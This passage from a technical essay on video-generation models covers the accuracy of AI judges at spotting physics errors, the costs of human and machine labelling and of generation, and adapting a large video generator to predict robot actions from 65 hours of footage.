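| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 71% |

By these figures, Claude missed about 4 violations and raised about 11 false alarms on the 225 clean videos, while GPT-6 Astra missed about 8 and raised about 3. The two open models missed over 40% of the violations. A developer who can afford the better closed models therefore has a reasonably accurate judge for this error.

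Even with a judge this good, many accepted videos will be faulty if the generator rarely produces correct ones. Suppose Claude accepts 95% of correct videos and 9% of faulty ones, roughly as it did here. If half of a generator's videos are correct, 91% of the accepted ones will be correct. That share falls to 54% if 10% of the generator's videos are correct, and to 10% if 1% are.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the type of error and on how the developer asks about it. Thozhiyoor's judges performed close to chance on most motions that were slightly wrong. *PhysicsLENS* (2026), a benchmark with human labels for 439 videos, found that many vision-language models were also near chance when asked directly whether a video was physically plausible. Asking more specific questions about physical errors improved the results.

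Brief errors are especially easy to miss. *Ego2Act* (2026) took 30 real recordings of people handling objects and corrupted about 3 seconds of each in several ways. Its judge looked at 24 evenly spaced frames, so a cut of 1.5 seconds resembled an ordinary gap between frames. The judge inspected the altered part closely in only 7% of videos for one kind of corruption and 13% for another, though it raised no false alarms on the unedited recordings. Such a judge could miss an object that vanishes for a second.

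*Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026) lists further problems found in earlier research, including unstable scores, sensitivity to the order of the videos, and a preference for output from the judge's own model family. The last of these is a reason for developers to be careful about using a judge from the same company as the generator.

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *RoboWorM* (2026), two people rated the physics of robot videos in 3-second sections and gave exactly the same rating in 53.6% of 8,093 cases. The labellers in *Non-penetrating World Models* agreed much more, perhaps because they mainly had to decide whether one kind of violation was present.

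### What the judgements cost

A person can probably compare two short videos in about a minute, which costs 25 cents at $15 an hour. This is the same as the short human caption priced earlier, but feedback needs far fewer labels than captioning.

| Labels | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference labels, as in *PhysMaster* | 500 | $125 |
| Human verdicts on the videos in Furuta's feedback training | 15,360 | $3,840 |
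| Machine captions for pretraining | 100 million | $43,000 to $143,000 |
| Human captions for pretraining | 100 million | $25 million |

The first row comes from *PhysMaster* (2025), which trains a separate network to extract physical information from the opening picture and pass it to the generator. *PhysMaster* reports that DPO with 500 human-labelled examples made the videos more physically accurate. Its developers used human labels because they consider AI judges' knowledge of physics flawed. Even having three people judge every video in Furuta's experiment would cost less than $12,000.

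Automatic judging is cheaper than human judging, though the difference is smaller than for captions. The judge in *PhyGround* (2026) uses a separate query for each question, which takes 5 to 7 queries per video. At an assumed price of one cent per query, it costs 5 to 7 cents per video, about a quarter of the cost of a human judge. Online training needs new verdicts throughout, so the total saving grows as training continues.

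Generating the videos may cost more than having people judge them. If a large generator takes ten minutes per video on a processor that rents for $3 an hour, each video costs 50 cents, twice as much as a person's judgement. A developer who wants 128 videos for each of 10,000 prompts would spend $640,000 on generation. So the labour cost described as a problem in the 2024 papers is a minor obstacle for feedback, but the compute cost grows as models get larger and successful videos get rarer.

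### Adapting a strong model with 65 hours of robot video

A strong base model can also be adapted with little new data. In *Most of the Way There* (November 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues adapted MiniMax H3, a video generator with 33 billion parameters, to predict what happens when a robot follows given commands. They kept all the original parameters fixed and trained 114 million new ones, equal to 0.34% of the model, on about 65 hours of robot video with recorded actions. This was ordinary training on recordings, without judgements of generated videos.

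Each block of H3 already contains settings, m, that depend on the noise level and adjust the block's signals. The team added a term for the robot's action:

new settings = m + W × a

Here, a is a list of 30 numbers that describe the positions and movements of the robot's hands, and W is a table of new parameters. Every entry in W starts at zero, so the actions have no effect at first and H3 keeps the abilities it learned in pretraining.

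The team compared each predicted video with a recording of a real robot carrying out the same commands. The score, out of 100, is based on both whether objects end up in the right state and how well the important parts of the picture match the recording. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Version | Average score | Objects in the right state |
|---|---|---|
| H3 without changes | 24.49 | 38.41 |
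| Trained on the robot videos without actions | 38.65 | 47.89 |
| With actions | 52.69 | 60.84 |
| With more training at high noise levels | 61.15 | 69.67 |
| With the end of the previous clip as a reference | 63.33 | 70.15 |

Robot footage without action labels added about 14 points, and the labels added about 14 more. The next 8.5 points came from changing how training was distributed over noise levels, with no new data or parameters. High noise levels matter because the model sets the layout and motion there, which fits Li's experiments, where the bouncing basketball's path was fixed early in generation.

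The adapted model came first on four of the five tracks in the public test. On the main track, it scored 73.48, while its closest rival, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 73.20 after training on over 1,000 hours of robot data and using a reward or judge. GE-Sim 2.0 was clearly better on the track for long videos with the same robot, where it scored 62.57 and the adapted model scored 56.43. The adapted model still accumulates errors as it continues from its own output.

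Wang and colleagues conclude that a strong base model already provides most of what such predictions need. Their results are consistent with this, but they tried the method on only one base model. The older systems they compared it with used different training methods and base models with at most 14 billion parameters, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the advantage comes from H3's size. To find out, someone would have to repeat the 65-hour training on smaller generators.

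Some research suggests that further training on actions and their results can matter more than upgrading the generator. *World-in-World* (2025) describes such training on recordings from two simulators, and tests navigation in scenes that were not in the training data. A stronger base model and further training on actions are not really alternatives, because H3 scored only 24.49 before it had learned what the robot's commands do, and 65 hours of video would hardly have been enough to teach a model from scratch how objects look and move.

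### When feedback is enough

Feedback can replace a larger model when the existing model already gets a scene right fairly often and a judge can recognise when it does. Errors in which objects pass through each other are a good candidate for feedback, because current judges detect most of them. For a developer who makes only a few videos, choosing among several attempts may be cheaper than retraining.

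Where correct videos are rare, scale and feedback work better together. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) uses a separate model, AoE, to evaluate and supervise models that predict video and robot actions together. When the researchers increased AoE's pretraining data from 500 to 9,500 hours, its zero-shot success rate, measured without training on the task, rose from 1.7% to 57.0%. If a video generator improved as much, the chance of eight attempts all failing would fall from 87% to almost zero, so nearly every group of eight would include a success that feedback could reinforce.

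New data are necessary when the model lacks the information. A model cannot learn from a "reject" verdict what a particular robot command does or how an unfamiliar material behaves. *WoW* (2025), a project on video models for robots, shows that the need for data also depends on task difficulty. As the training set grew from 30,000 to 2 million samples, results on easy tasks began to level off, while those on hard tasks kept improving.

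A developer can find out which case applies by having a person judge 128 videos for one prompt, which costs about $32 plus the cost of generating them. If none of the videos is right, the success rate is probably below about 2%, and the money is likely better spent on relevant footage or a stronger base model than on feedback.
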